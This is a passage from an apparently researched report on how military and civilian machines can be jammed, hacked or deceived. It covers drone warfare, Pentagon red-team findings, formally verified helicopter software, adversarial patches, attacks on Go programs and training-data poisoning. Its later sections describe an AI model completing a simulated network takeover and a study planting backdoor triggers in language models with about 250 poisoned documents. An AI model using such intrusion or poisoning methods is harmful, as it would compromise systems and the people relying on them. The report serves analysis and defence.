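- **Russian attack drones in part of the Kharkiv region, May 2026:** 90%, according to one Ukrainian drone operator quoted in Gwara Media's *Russians expand area for using fiber optic drones in Kharkiv Oblast* (2026).

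The first figure is plausible. The Ukrainian defence ministry counted 374,000 fibre-optic drones received through its procurement agency in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026). The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, puts Ukraine's total FPV production that year at about three million, so the fibre-optic share would be roughly 12%. In early 2026, the ministry's monthly deliveries were nearly three times the previous year's rate. That makes the National Guard's increase believable, though the Guard is only one service and may be better supplied than others.

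The Russian figure is the weakest. It comes from one man in one area, and if Ukrainian jammers stop many of the radio-controlled drones, drones with cables will be overrepresented among those he sees attacking.

The cable's effect in battle is harder to measure. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found that a disproportionate share of Russia's published videos of fibre-optic strikes between August 2024 and September 2025 came from Kursk, where Ukraine lost 25% more vehicles than Russia. It describes this loss ratio as unprecedented and says the drones contributed to it. But Russian war bloggers choose which videos to publish, and Ukraine's supply lines in Kursk were also exposed to other weapons.

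A fibre-optic cable prevents the enemy from interfering with a drone's control link while letting the pilot keep using it. As long as the cable holds, the pilot can still abandon the attack at the last moment. One of the most effective defences against jamming in this war therefore does not make the weapon any harder for its own side to stop.

### Drones that finish the attack alone

A drone with onboard target tracking can hit its target even if it loses its link near the end of its flight. With the VGI-9, one of the most widely used Ukrainian systems, a pilot enters a PIN code to enable the targeting function and flies the drone towards the target. If jamming begins, a cruise mode can hold the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area. Once the pilot finds a target in the video and locks on to it, the software steers the drone the rest of the way.

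A similar product, ZIR, can lock on from 1 kilometre away, according to CSIS. This is well outside a jamming bubble of 200 to 300 metres, so the drone no longer needs the pilot's signal when jamming cuts it off. Most of these systems are still semi-autonomous because the pilot chooses the target.

Ordinary FPV drones could be much more reliable. *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, a February 2025 report by the British defence institute RUSI, found that 60 to 80% of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the part of the front and the pilot's skill. The researchers had good access to Ukrainian forces, but their figure covers failures of every kind, including pilot error and faulty parts.

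CSIS says that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from around 10 to 20% to around 70 to 80%. There are several reasons to be careful with this comparison:

- The low figure comes from interviews with frontline operators, who put most missions at 10 to 15% but highly skilled pilots at 30 to 50%. For a skilled pilot, the improvement would be between about 1.4 and 2.7 times, much less than the three to four times that CSIS gives overall.
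- Many of the people CSIS interviewed make or use the equipment. Their estimates are useful, but they are no substitute for a trial in which similar crews attack similar targets with and without the software.
- The software helps with more than jamming. CSIS also blames missed targets on inexperienced pilots, hills that block the signal, and video that arrives two or three seconds late. A higher hit rate therefore does not show how much of the gain comes from resisting jamming.
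- A hit means landing within a "reasonable radius", so a drone may strike a tank without reaching the weak part of its armour.

It is much more certain that lock-on makes jamming less effective than how much less effective. Lock-on removes the need for a signal in the last few hundred metres, where, according to the jamming formula, the defender has the greatest advantage.

These drones were rare when CSIS wrote about them. Ukraine bought 10,000 with AI guidance in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly two million it built. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, estimated that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought in 2025 (Breaking Defense, 2025). No published target supports that estimate, and it doesn't show how many AI-guided drones were in service.

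Total losses are an even less reliable guide to how often jamming succeeds. Molloy puts Ukraine's monthly drone use at about 10,000 in 2024 and more than 200,000 in 2025, but the first number is hard to reconcile with production of nearly two million in 2024. Both numbers also include FPV drones that hit their targets, since those are used up too.

### What is left to attack

Onboard tracking takes over only after a person or program has chosen a target. If long-range jamming cuts the video before the pilot has found one, the drone has nothing to lock on to. A fully autonomous weapon such as Russia's V2U avoids this problem by searching for targets on its own, though its own side may then be unable to recall it.

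Longer flights without a pilot also leave more time for mistakes. An expert interviewed for *Without GPS and constant communication*, an article by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, warned that a drone sent 200 kilometres on its own could have a system error and endanger friendly forces or civilians. He expects operators to remain necessary in the medium term, if only to guide the drone to the right area.

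A drone that needs no link can still fail to reach its target. Ukraine's long-range strike drones follow routes that planners map before launch, yet only about 10% reach well-defended targets, according to Ukrainian officers cited by RUSI researchers and reported in Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. The officers' estimate covers all Russian air defences, including guns and missiles as well as jamming.

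Military systems are not consistently harder to jam than civilian ones either. A delivery drone is easier to jam than the V2U, but a car's lane-keeping system has no radio link to jam. A machine's vulnerability depends on which outside signals it needs, and designers in both fields can build machines that need fewer of them by accepting more weight, higher cost or less accuracy.

Autonomy therefore removes the link as a target and makes the sensors and the model more important. Smoke or darkness can blind a camera. According to CSIS, Ukrainian engineers have to keep retraining their target-recognition models because Russian forces keep changing their decoys and camouflage.

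## Breaking into the software

A drone that no longer has a radio link still runs on software, which an intruder may be able to take over. A jammer affects only machines within its range while it is transmitting, but a break-in can go unnoticed for months and may work on every machine that runs the same code.

An intruder needs a point of entry, such as a USB socket, and then a flaw. In one common kind, a program copies a message into a fixed amount of memory without checking that it fits. If the message is too long, the excess overwrites adjacent memory, and an attacker can use this to take over the program. Many intruders don't need such a flaw because someone has left a default password in place. Once inside, they look for more passwords and flaws until they control the part of the machine they want.

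### What the Pentagon's testers found

The Pentagon has red teams test its weapons before they enter service. The Government Accountability Office's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) draws on reports of such tests from 2012 to 2017. Nearly all the major weapons programmes that went through operational testing in those years had flaws that could have let an enemy wreck the weapon's mission.

In one test, two people got into a weapon system in an hour and took full control of it in a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several weapons used commercial or open-source software with the default password unchanged, so testers looked it up on the internet. One team could see the operators' screens in real time and manipulate the system, and another showed users a pop-up message telling them to insert two quarters to continue.

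A Pentagon test official told GAO that the time taken to crack a password is a poor measure of security, since a determined enemy could spend months or years on it. This objection is fair, and it also applies to the one-hour break-in. The testers' tools are better evidence of how secure the weapons are. The Pentagon sorts attackers into four levels of skill, and the testers used no tools above the third level. On some weapons, a simple scan that most attackers would try first made parts of the system shut down.

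The crews often failed to notice the testers' intrusions. One team worked inside a system for several weeks undetected, and another escaped detection even though it deliberately made its activity obvious. When testers briefly disabled a system by rebooting it, its operators did not suspect an attack because the system often crashed. On another weapon, the alarm correctly detected the intruders, but the crew had stopped paying attention to it because it always showed red.

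These failures also weaken the owner's control. Operators who do not know that an intruder is inside have no reason to shut the system down, and those who do notice may still fail to stop the intruder. In one test, the operators spotted the testers and tried to block them, but the testers easily got round the block. Some known flaws also went unfixed. One programme had corrected only one of the 20 flaws identified in an earlier assessment, and its officials blamed a contractor's error.

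GAO looked at weapons in development, so their makers may have fixed some of these flaws before delivery. For secrecy, it did not name the weapons or say how many each kind of attack worked against. Few of them probably contained AI in the modern sense. The tests were limited in time and sophistication, and GAO concluded that the flaws the Pentagon knew about were probably a fraction of the total, though some programme officials dismissed the test results as unrealistic.

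### Whether security has improved since

The Pentagon began to take the security of its weapons more seriously around 2014, so the tests GAO reviewed mostly reflect older practice. The department's independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), found that red teams had more trouble getting into military networks in 2018, according to Edwards (2019) in *DoD's Operational Test & Evaluation Report Assesses Pentagon's Cybersecurity Posture*. But DOT&E did not think that the defences were improving faster than the attackers.

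DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) has the newest figures. The office judged whether 12 systems could survive the threats they were likely to face. Six could, two partly could and four could not. In the previous nine years, it had judged only 40 of 132 systems able to survive.

Twelve systems are too few to be sure that the rise from 30% to 50% is progress. If the true pass rate were still 30%, six or more of 12 systems would pass about one time in eight. The measure covers missiles, electronic attack and chemical weapons as well as hacking, but DOT&E attributes the failures mainly to cyber weaknesses.

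Testing was often incomplete. DOT&E considered it fully adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, and one limitation it lists is that cyber testers were not allowed to test some networks and subsystems. DOT&E also had too little data to judge how well the tools US Cyber Command uses for its own operations would withstand a cyber-attack.

Future results may be even harder to interpret, because a fall in reported flaws could mean only that testers had looked at fewer weapons. In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered the test office to drop any work that the law did not require and to cut its civilian staff. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) examined the consequences. The office lost nearly 100 civilian posts, and some of the remaining staff took on weapons outside their expertise, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*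 (2026). Staff told GAO they were concerned that the armed services could use a fast-track purchasing route to avoid certain tests. In February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of about 110 programmes on that route, according to Military Times's *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

The public may also see less of the office's findings. The Pentagon removed links to the office's annual reports from its website, calling this a measure to strengthen operational security, though the watchdog group POGO found that the files were still online.

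### The Army's command network

The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control system is closer to the software-heavy, AI-assisted systems that armed forces now want. It combines data from sensors, vehicles and units so that commanders can see and act on it. Anduril leads a group of companies, including Palantir and Microsoft, that is building a prototype.

Reuters and Breaking Defense reported in October 2025 that an Army technology official had warned colleagues in an internal memo the month before to treat the prototype as "very high risk". The official wrote that an enemy could gain lasting, undetected access. Any authorised user could reach all the applications and data, whatever their security clearance, and the system kept no record of what they did. It also ran programs from other companies that had not been through the Army's security checks, one of which had 25 serious flaws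 in its code.

The Army's chief information officer replied that the memo was part of the normal process of finding and fixing weaknesses. Anduril called it an outdated snapshot, and Palantir said that nobody had found any vulnerabilities in its platform. These replies don't contradict the memo, because the flaws could have existed in September and been fixed by October. The Army had found them in a prototype, which is the right time to find them. But weak limits on who can see what and no record of what users do are basic mistakes of the kind that GAO had described seven years earlier, and buying from newer technology companies had not prevented them.

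### The helicopter that kept its attackers out

The best evidence that engineers can make a military machine hard to hack comes from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Its researchers worked on a modified hobby quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot.

They began by letting a red team attack both aircraft as they were. The team broke into the quadcopter "trivially" in several ways, and into the Little Bird within an hour, according to Cofer, Gacek and colleagues in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*. DARPA's *HACMS* recounts that Boeing's engineers had been confident the helicopter was immune. The attackers could have crashed it or sent it wherever they liked, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*,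 an article on the programme by members of the team that developed its most important software.

The Little Bird has a flight computer, which flies the aircraft, and a mission computer, which communicates with the ground station and runs the camera. The original software on the mission computer was a single block of 87,000 lines of code running on Linux. An intruder who found a flaw anywhere in it could reach everything else, including the link to the flight computer.

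The new design used seL4, a microkernel with about 10,000 lines of code. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which parts of memory and which can send messages to each other. Researchers have proved mathematically, with a computer checking every step, that seL4's code does what its specification requires. They have also proved that a program running on a correctly configured seL4 system cannot read or change another program's data without permission.

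Boeing's engineers first moved all the old mission software onto seL4 inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer. This added no security by itself, because a flaw still exposed everything in the virtual machine. They then divided the software into compartments with limited communication between them. Finally, they rewrote the communications, encryption and mission-management programs in Ivory, a programming language that rules out many common memory errors.

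They left the camera software unchanged, running on its own copy of Linux, and expected it to contain flaws. An attacker who took over the camera software could send false data to the mission-management program, which checks what it receives. The attacker could not access the encryption keys or command the flight computer.

DARPA gave the red team six weeks to attack the new version. The team had the design documents and the source code but failed to break in. The researchers then gave it full control of the camera's software compartment, as if an earlier attack had succeeded, and it could not get out. In February 2017 the team attacked again while the helicopter was flying with people on board. One attack came from the camera software and was meant to change the route. The other came from a compromised USB device of the sort a maintenance worker might plug in. The attacks succeeded against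 some subsystems, but the helicopter flew on safely.

The red team concluded that the aircraft resisted most forms of attack "to a degree rarely seen even in hardened, fielded systems". This is strong praise for the method, and it also suggests that most weapons already in service are easier to hack. DARPA has since used the tools on satellites and self-driving convoy trucks, and claims that nobody has hacked the system. The strength of that evidence depends on how hard people have tried since the six weeks ended.

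### What the proofs leave out

DARPA's account also claims that the hackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in the camera's compartment. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* more cautiously says that the researchers proved properties of the kernel and of the way it enforces compartments, but that the argument from there to the security of the whole aircraft is still informal. The Little Bird's flight computer ran a commercial operating system that had no such proof, which the team accepted because the mission computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world.

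The proofs also depend on the hardware behaving as its makers describe, so a faulty or sabotaged chip could undermine them. The security argument depends on the encryption being sound, and it does not cover timing channels, in which one program obtains a secret by measuring how long another takes to do something.

Cofer and colleagues exclude jamming, because nobody can stop an enemy from transmitting on the same frequency. They also offer no defence against an attacker who steals an authorised operator's identity. Verified software is also vulnerable to false satellite signals, because it will process a well-formed but wrong position as its specification requires.

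Learned components are the most important gap in formal verification for military AI. A proof needs an exact specification to check the code against, and nobody can write one for "recognise a tank" that covers every tank in every kind of weather. Engineers could put an image-recognition model in a separate compartment, as Boeing did with the camera, to limit what an intruder could reach from it. But a missile has to act on its seeker's output, even when a decoy has made that output wrong.

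Cofer and colleagues assumed from the start of the programme that an authorised user may give the aircraft any order, including one that would crash it. They required the software to reject unauthorised commands and to carry out authorised ones promptly unless the enemy is blocking the link. Hardening the software against the enemy therefore kept the owner's stop command and made that command harder for an intruder to disable.

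### Cars, drones and robots

HACMS also allows a rare comparison, because the same red team attacked a civilian machine and a military one. The hobby quadcopter was somewhat easier to break into than the Little Bird at the start, but by the end the red team found no exploitable flaw in the rebuilt parts of either. The comparison is limited because Boeing had designed the original Little Bird for safety rather than security. Still, the rebuilding made far more difference than whether the aircraft was military. The HACMS team has published its software and tools, so a civilian manufacturer could use them too.

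Most civilian manufacturers have not gone that far, and outsiders regularly break into their products:

- **Cars.** In 2015 two researchers took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the internet. They entered through a connected component, moved from there to the car's internal network, and could then shut off the engine and control the brakes. In January 2025 Sam Curry and Shubham Shah disclosed that a flaw in a Subaru website for employees had let them unlock, start and track cars remotely. A few months later the security company PCAutomotive showed that it could turn the steering wheel of a 2020 Nissan Leaf from a distance. Competitors at Pwn2Own Automotive, a hacking contest in Tokyo, demonstrated 76 previously unknown flaws in car systems and chargers in January 2026.
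- **Drones.** German researchers reported in 2023 that they had found 16 flaws in drones made by DJI, the largest manufacturer of consumer drones. Some of these would have let an attacker crash a drone in flight.
- **Robots.** In September 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a flaw in the Bluetooth set-up of several walking robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. An attacker nearby could take full control of one robot, which could then infect others within range.

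Similar mistakes appear in both civilian machines and weapons, including weak passwords, missing encryption and easy movement from a minor component to a critical one. These results do not show that civilian machines are easier to break into. The Jeep researchers started with a car that anyone could buy, whereas the Pentagon's testers worked with the owner's permission and sometimes from inside its networks. Successful attacks are also much more likely to be made public than failed ones.

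Military and civilian systems differ more in how many machines one flaw exposes. Subaru's customers all depended on the same company servers, so a single faulty website put millions of cars at risk. Few weapons have an equivalent, because armies do not usually let manufacturers control their vehicles over the internet. However, outsiders who find a car's flaws can embarrass the maker into fixing them, while a missile's flaws may remain undiscovered until an enemy finds them.

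### Slow patches and isolated networks

When a company releases a software patch, it also shows attackers where the flaw was, which puts everyone who has not installed the patch at greater risk. In 2017 intruders stole the personal data of more than 145 million people from the credit agency Equifax by using a flaw for which a patch had been available for about two months.

Weapons can stay exposed for much longer. Officials on one programme told GAO that they were supposed to install patches within 21 days of release, but that fully testing a patch could take months. Testing takes that long because the systems are complex and changing one component can affect others. Some weapons can receive new software only when they return to particular locations.

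How quickly a civilian company can fix a flaw depends on where the faulty code is. Subaru fixed its website within a day because the code was on its own servers, while the Jeep's maker had to recall 1.4 million vehicles because the code was in the cars. A weapon's flaws are mostly in the weapon itself, and its owner may not be able to recall it in the middle of a war.

The usual defense against hacking is isolation. An air-gapped system has no connection to the internet or any other outside network, so most hackers can't reach it. An attacker has to recruit an insider, tamper with a part or get physically close. Even after getting in, sending new instructions or getting stolen data out is difficult. One weapon in GAO's review kept out remote attackers, but not insiders or people who could get near it, such as visitors touring a ship.

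But people still have to carry maps, mission plans and software updates across the air gap on USB sticks and discs, and an attacker can hide malicious code on these. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and came to light in 2010, is widely believed to have reached them this way. Radio and radar receivers also take in signals from outside, and a weapon may be connected to other systems through a ship's electrical system. GAO said that weapons with no direct internet connection had more ways in than they might appear to have, after several programme officials told it that the lack of a connection made their weapons safer.

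Armed forces also connect isolated networks on purpose, using equipment that lets only approved data pass between different levels of secrecy. DOT&E reviewed this equipment in 2023 and found that it needed more testing against cyber-attack. In 2022, DOT&E had endorsed designing military networks on the assumption that an enemy is already inside, and said that years of its own assessments supported this assumption. The compartments in the Little Bird apply the same principle within a single machine.

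Isolation also slows the defenders. Staff have to bring in each patch by hand, and specialists elsewhere cannot monitor the network for intruders. A weapon on an isolated network may therefore be fairly easy to hack for someone who has already got in, though very hard for an outsider.

### How AI changes attack and defence

Until recently, finding and exploiting flaws took skilled people, who are scarce. AI models can now do part of this work. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The model had to take over a simulated company network in 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a person about 20 hours. It was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average.

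The simulated network had no defenders watching it, and setting off alarms carried no penalty for the model. A well-run company or weapon system would be a harder target, but the crews in GAO's review who ignored their alarms may not have been much harder to get past than the simulation. Weapons also often use unusual equipment and are hard to reach. Even a model that is good at breaking into office networks needs someone to carry its code across an air gap.

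AI could do the most harm to system owners who are slow to install patches. If a model can work out from a patch how to attack the flaw it fixes, attackers may need hours instead of weeks, while an army that tests each patch for months leaves the flaw open as long as before.

Defenders can use the same abilities. In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, teams built systems that searched widely used open-source software for flaws and repaired them without human help. The organisers had planted flaws in the software, and the systems found 86% of these and patched 68%, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws. A weapons manufacturer could run such a system on its own code before delivery, when repairs are cheapest. After delivery, the system would still speed up the search for flaws, but somebody would have to test and install each repair.

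*Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025) reports that at the start of 2025 the Pentagon's testers lacked the right facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate major weapons against AI and cyber threats. The staff cuts came four months later.

AI may also reduce the work needed for proofs like those for seL4. The original seL4 proof took roughly 20 person-years, so engineers verify only the most critical code. In early 2026 Leonardo de Moura, who created the proof language Lean, described an experiment in which the Claude model rewrote a widely used data-compression library in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original. A separate program checks each step of the proof, so users don't have to trust the model's reasoning.

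Another researcher, Kiran Gopinathan, then used AI to attack the result. He found no memory errors in the verified code. However, he found a way to crash the part that reads archive files, which nobody had verified, and a memory error in the software that runs all Lean programs. If proofs took less work, engineers could verify more of the software in a drone or a car, but people would still have to decide what to prove and check what the proofs don't cover.

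## Deceiving the model

A missile could fly at a decoy even if engineers had proved every line of its software correct. A learned model computes its answers from weights instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Training adjusts these weights until the model gives the right answers on a large set of examples. The model usually does well on inputs that resemble those examples, but its answers to other inputs are unreliable. Attackers look for such inputs to put in front of its sensors.

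### How an adversarial input works

In its standard form, an adversarial input is an ordinary input x plus a small change δ that solves this problem:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here f is the model, y is the correct answer, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The size of the change is ‖δ‖, and ε is the largest size the attacker allows. If ‖δ‖ measures the biggest change to any one pixel, a person would see no difference when ε is small enough. The attacker uses the same mathematics that training uses to lower the loss, but raises it by adjusting the image while the weights stay fixed.

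A tiny change to an image can be enough to deceive a model because an image contains so many numbers. Suppose a very simple model multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. If each number lies between 0 and 1 and every weight has a size of 0.01, an attacker can lower the score by about 15 by shifting each number by 0.01 in whichever direction reduces the score. Random noise of the same strength would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.04. Real models are more complicated, but many behave similarly when the changes to the input are small.

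An enemy on the ground who cannot alter every pixel in a drone's camera image can instead print an adversarial patch and stick it to a vehicle. The patch changes only one region of the image but can change it by any amount. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, started with a patch of random colours and pasted it digitally into photographs of cars, varying its size, angle and brightness each time. They repeatedly adjusted the colours to lower the detector's highest confidence score for the presence of an object. Their procedure also penalised colours that a printer could not reproduce and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

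This calculation requires the model's weights. An attacker without them can train a substitute model and design the patch to fool that. Models that learn the same task from similar pictures tend to learn similar features, so an input that fools the substitute often fools the target too. How well this works varies a lot. *VFACamou* (2026) tested clothing patterns meant to hide people from eight detectors, and the attack scores for its own pattern ranged from 40 to 96. An older pattern it tested scored 48 against one detector and 0.1 against a newer detector from the same family.

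### Tests on vehicles and aircraft

Printed patches have worked in some outdoor tests and failed completely in others. Du and colleagues put theirs on or around real cars and filmed them from a tenth-floor balcony, about 40 metres up, and from a drone at 60 metres. The detector's confidence fell by 25 to 80%, depending on the car, the light and the position of the patch. Such a fall does not always hide the car, because a detector typically reports a car when its confidence exceeds a threshold such as 0.5. A drop from 0.91 to 0.29, which happened in one case, would hide the car at that threshold, but a drop of 25% may not. The attackers also had the advantage of knowing the detector's weights and designing the patches with photographs of the same street and car park.

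*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports a very different result. The team, mostly from the research organisation RAND, drove a Jeep around a desert property in California with patches on its roof or on the ground, while a drone filmed it, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres). The larger patch had cut one model's accuracy score from 0.45 to zero when it was pasted digitally into test images, but the printed patches, which were four feet wide, did not work in any frame.

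Hartnett and colleagues' printed patches probably failed because of their scale. In one digital test, shrinking the patch to about 90% of its size cancelled its effect, and one of the printed patches was roughly 40 times smaller in each direction than its training images implied. Du and colleagues had trained their patches at realistic sizes, while Hartnett and colleagues varied the size for only one patch, which did not help. The failure of the printed patches is therefore good evidence that these attacks are fragile, but weaker evidence that a well-prepared enemy would fail.

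The most careful recent test is by Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*. They limited their decals to colours their printer could produce and to the flat panels a vehicle really has. In simulation, with the camera almost directly overhead, a decal succeeded against a segmentation model, which labels every pixel, 69% of the time from 19 to 30 metres but only 4% from 50 to 63 metres. Against ordinary detectors, the designed decals beat plain markings of the same size by at most 2.6 percentage points.

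Shrestha and colleagues then stuck printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances equivalent to that range of heights. None of the 21 attempts fooled the detector. With so few attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 13.3% (the 95% upper confidence limit, where (1 − p)²¹ = 0.05), so the result is consistent with the 12.1% predicted in simulation. They warn that this limit does not apply to full-size vehicles outdoors.

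Plain markings matter because covering part of a car with anything makes it harder to recognise. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, found that a digital patch on the roof cut a detector's accuracy from 56% to 6%. A random pattern of the same size cut it to 20%, so about 70% of the damage needed no clever design. (Their outdoor figures are those of Du and colleagues, so they do not add a second field test.)

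Covering the whole vehicle seems to work better. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a patterned film on a 1:18 model car fooled three groups of detectors in 66 to 73% of attempts. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports a 100% success rate, but it used a 3D-printed car, a projected background and only a few images. Neither result shows how well the camouflage would work on a real military vehicle covered in mud.

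Aircraft vary widely in size, which makes a standard patch less useful. Shrestha and colleagues cite earlier work finding that a patch small enough to fit a small aircraft is too small to affect the detection of a large one. Russia tried something cruder in 2023, when its crews laid car tyres on the wings of bombers parked in the open. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that the tyres made it hard for many computer vision models to recognise a plane, but she gave no success rate.

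Armies can also use cheap physical concealment, such as branches and netting. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) introduced a set of 303 photographs of seven types of military vehicle under branches, netting or multi-wavelength camouflage. The detector had more trouble telling similar types apart than finding the vehicles. Many adversarial patterns, by contrast, are conspicuous to people or need colours that are hard to make in real pigments, according to *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026). A bright patch that hides a truck from a drone's software could make it easier for the pilot to see.

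A patch also attacks only the recognition step. When a drone's pilot picks the target and locks on, the software may only need to track that part of the image, whether or not it recognises a vehicle there. A bold printed pattern might even make the target easier to track. The patch would matter more against a weapon that searches for targets by itself.

### Road signs and commercial cars

Attacks on civilian vision systems have had higher published success rates. For *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. Their classifier classified it as a speed limit sign in 84.8% of the frames. They had trained that classifier themselves, so the experiment did not show that a commercial car would misclassify the sign.

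Ningfei Wang and colleagues tested commercial cars in a 2025 study, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. Some attacks worked every time against a particular car's sign recognition, but overall they succeeded much less often than academic tests had suggested. One reason is that many cars store a sign in memory once they detect it, so an attacker trying to hide the sign has to keep the car from detecting it throughout the approach.

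These results do not suggest that military vision systems are better protected. A road sign is easier to use in an attack because it is flat, faces the camera and is a few metres away, while a drone may see a vehicle from any angle and from 100 metres up. But an attack on a civilian survey drone would face the same difficulty. Simple engineering, such as memory across frames or a second kind of sensor, helps protect both military and civilian systems, and so does adversarial training, which adds attacks to the training examples. Bartoldson and colleagues reported in 2024 that their best classifier of small images was right about 94% of the time normally and 74% under a standard attack, which is real progress but still a poor result for a weapon.

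### Beating superhuman Go programs

Experiments with the board game Go are the best evidence that a more capable model is not necessarily harder to fool. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo, which plays far better than any person. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it plays Go so badly that amateurs can beat it.

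In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacking program lets KataGo surround a small group with a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save its stones, probably because such rings seldom arise when it practises against itself. A person can learn the trick. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, used it to win 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play. The attacking program also beat other superhuman Go programs without further training, though in only a small share of games.

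KataGo's developer added such positions to its training, and Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this and two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They trained new attackers against each defended program:

| Defence | Games the new attacker won |
|---|---|
| Training on positions of the known kind | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of attack and retraining | 81% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

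Some of the defences stopped the original attack, but most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same ring. The defended programs had apparently learned to recognise particular examples of this trap but not the general pattern.

Go programs that were strong on average still lost to opponents who steered the game into positions they played badly. This happened even though Go should be an easy setting for building a robust system, since the rules never change and the program is always designed to face an opponent. A targeting model that recognises 99% of the vehicles in its test set could likewise fail on a vehicle disguised to fool that model.

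The Go attackers, however, could practise against KataGo as often as they needed because anyone can download it. An enemy who sees a missile only a few times a month cannot search for weaknesses that way. The experiments show that superhuman systems can have such weaknesses, but not how quickly someone could find one in a secret weapon.

### Data poisoning

An attacker who can reach the training data can create a weakness instead of finding one. The usual method is to plant a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger the attacker has chosen. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a road-sign detector that classified most signs correctly but misclassified more than 90% of stop signs as speed limit signs when they carried a small sticker. If a weapon's model had a backdoor, an enemy could secretly disable it just by painting the trigger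 on his vehicles. Ordinary accuracy tests would probably not reveal the backdoor, because the test images would not contain the trigger.

Researchers had often assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained language models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

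About 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work at every model size, while 100 did not work reliably. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, but the extra text did not weaken the attack, even though the 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the larger model's training data. Anyone can publish 250 web pages, but getting them into the data a developer selects for training is harder.

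The study made models produce gibberish, a simple failure that is easy to measure. It did not show that so few documents could make a model write insecure code or ignore its safety rules on command. The largest model tested was small compared with today's leading models, and the researchers could not say whether the pattern would hold at greater scale or whether the backdoor would survive all the later training that companies give their products. The models processed text, so the figure of 250 documents cannot be used to estimate how many images it would take to poison a missile seeker.

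Armies can partly protect their training data by collecting it themselves and recording where each image came from. But a targeting model needs recent pictures of enemy vehicles, and the enemy decides what those vehicles look like. If the enemy paints the same mark on thousands of decoys, the army may train its model to associate that mark with decoys, and the enemy can then paint it on real tanks. Armed forces also adopt commercial models, whose training data they did not choose.

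### How the Pentagon has responded

American officials saw these weaknesses as an opportunity as well as a threat. Breaking Defense's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* reports on a 2019 conference at which Mike Kramer, who worked on countering improvised threats at the Pentagon, dismissed fears of unstoppable enemy robots. "This is an attack surface," he said. Nick Wager of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency called such a machine "easier to defeat than a human". Their view was almost the opposite of the argument that military AI will be hard to stop, but they offered no test results, and officials whose job is to defeat enemy equipment may well be optimistic. The interest in defeating autonomous machines went beyond these speakers. In 2020 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, completed a study of the subject called *Counter Autonomy*.

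In 2019 DARPA launched Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), a programme to protect American models. Its public output was mostly tools, data and research papers, including Armory, a system for testing defences against attacks, and APRICOT, a collection of more than a thousand photographs of printed patches in ordinary scenes. GARD also supported the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, the free software that Hartnett and colleagues used to make their patches. These tools let developers compare defences under the same conditions, but they do not measure how often an enemy could fool a weapon in service.

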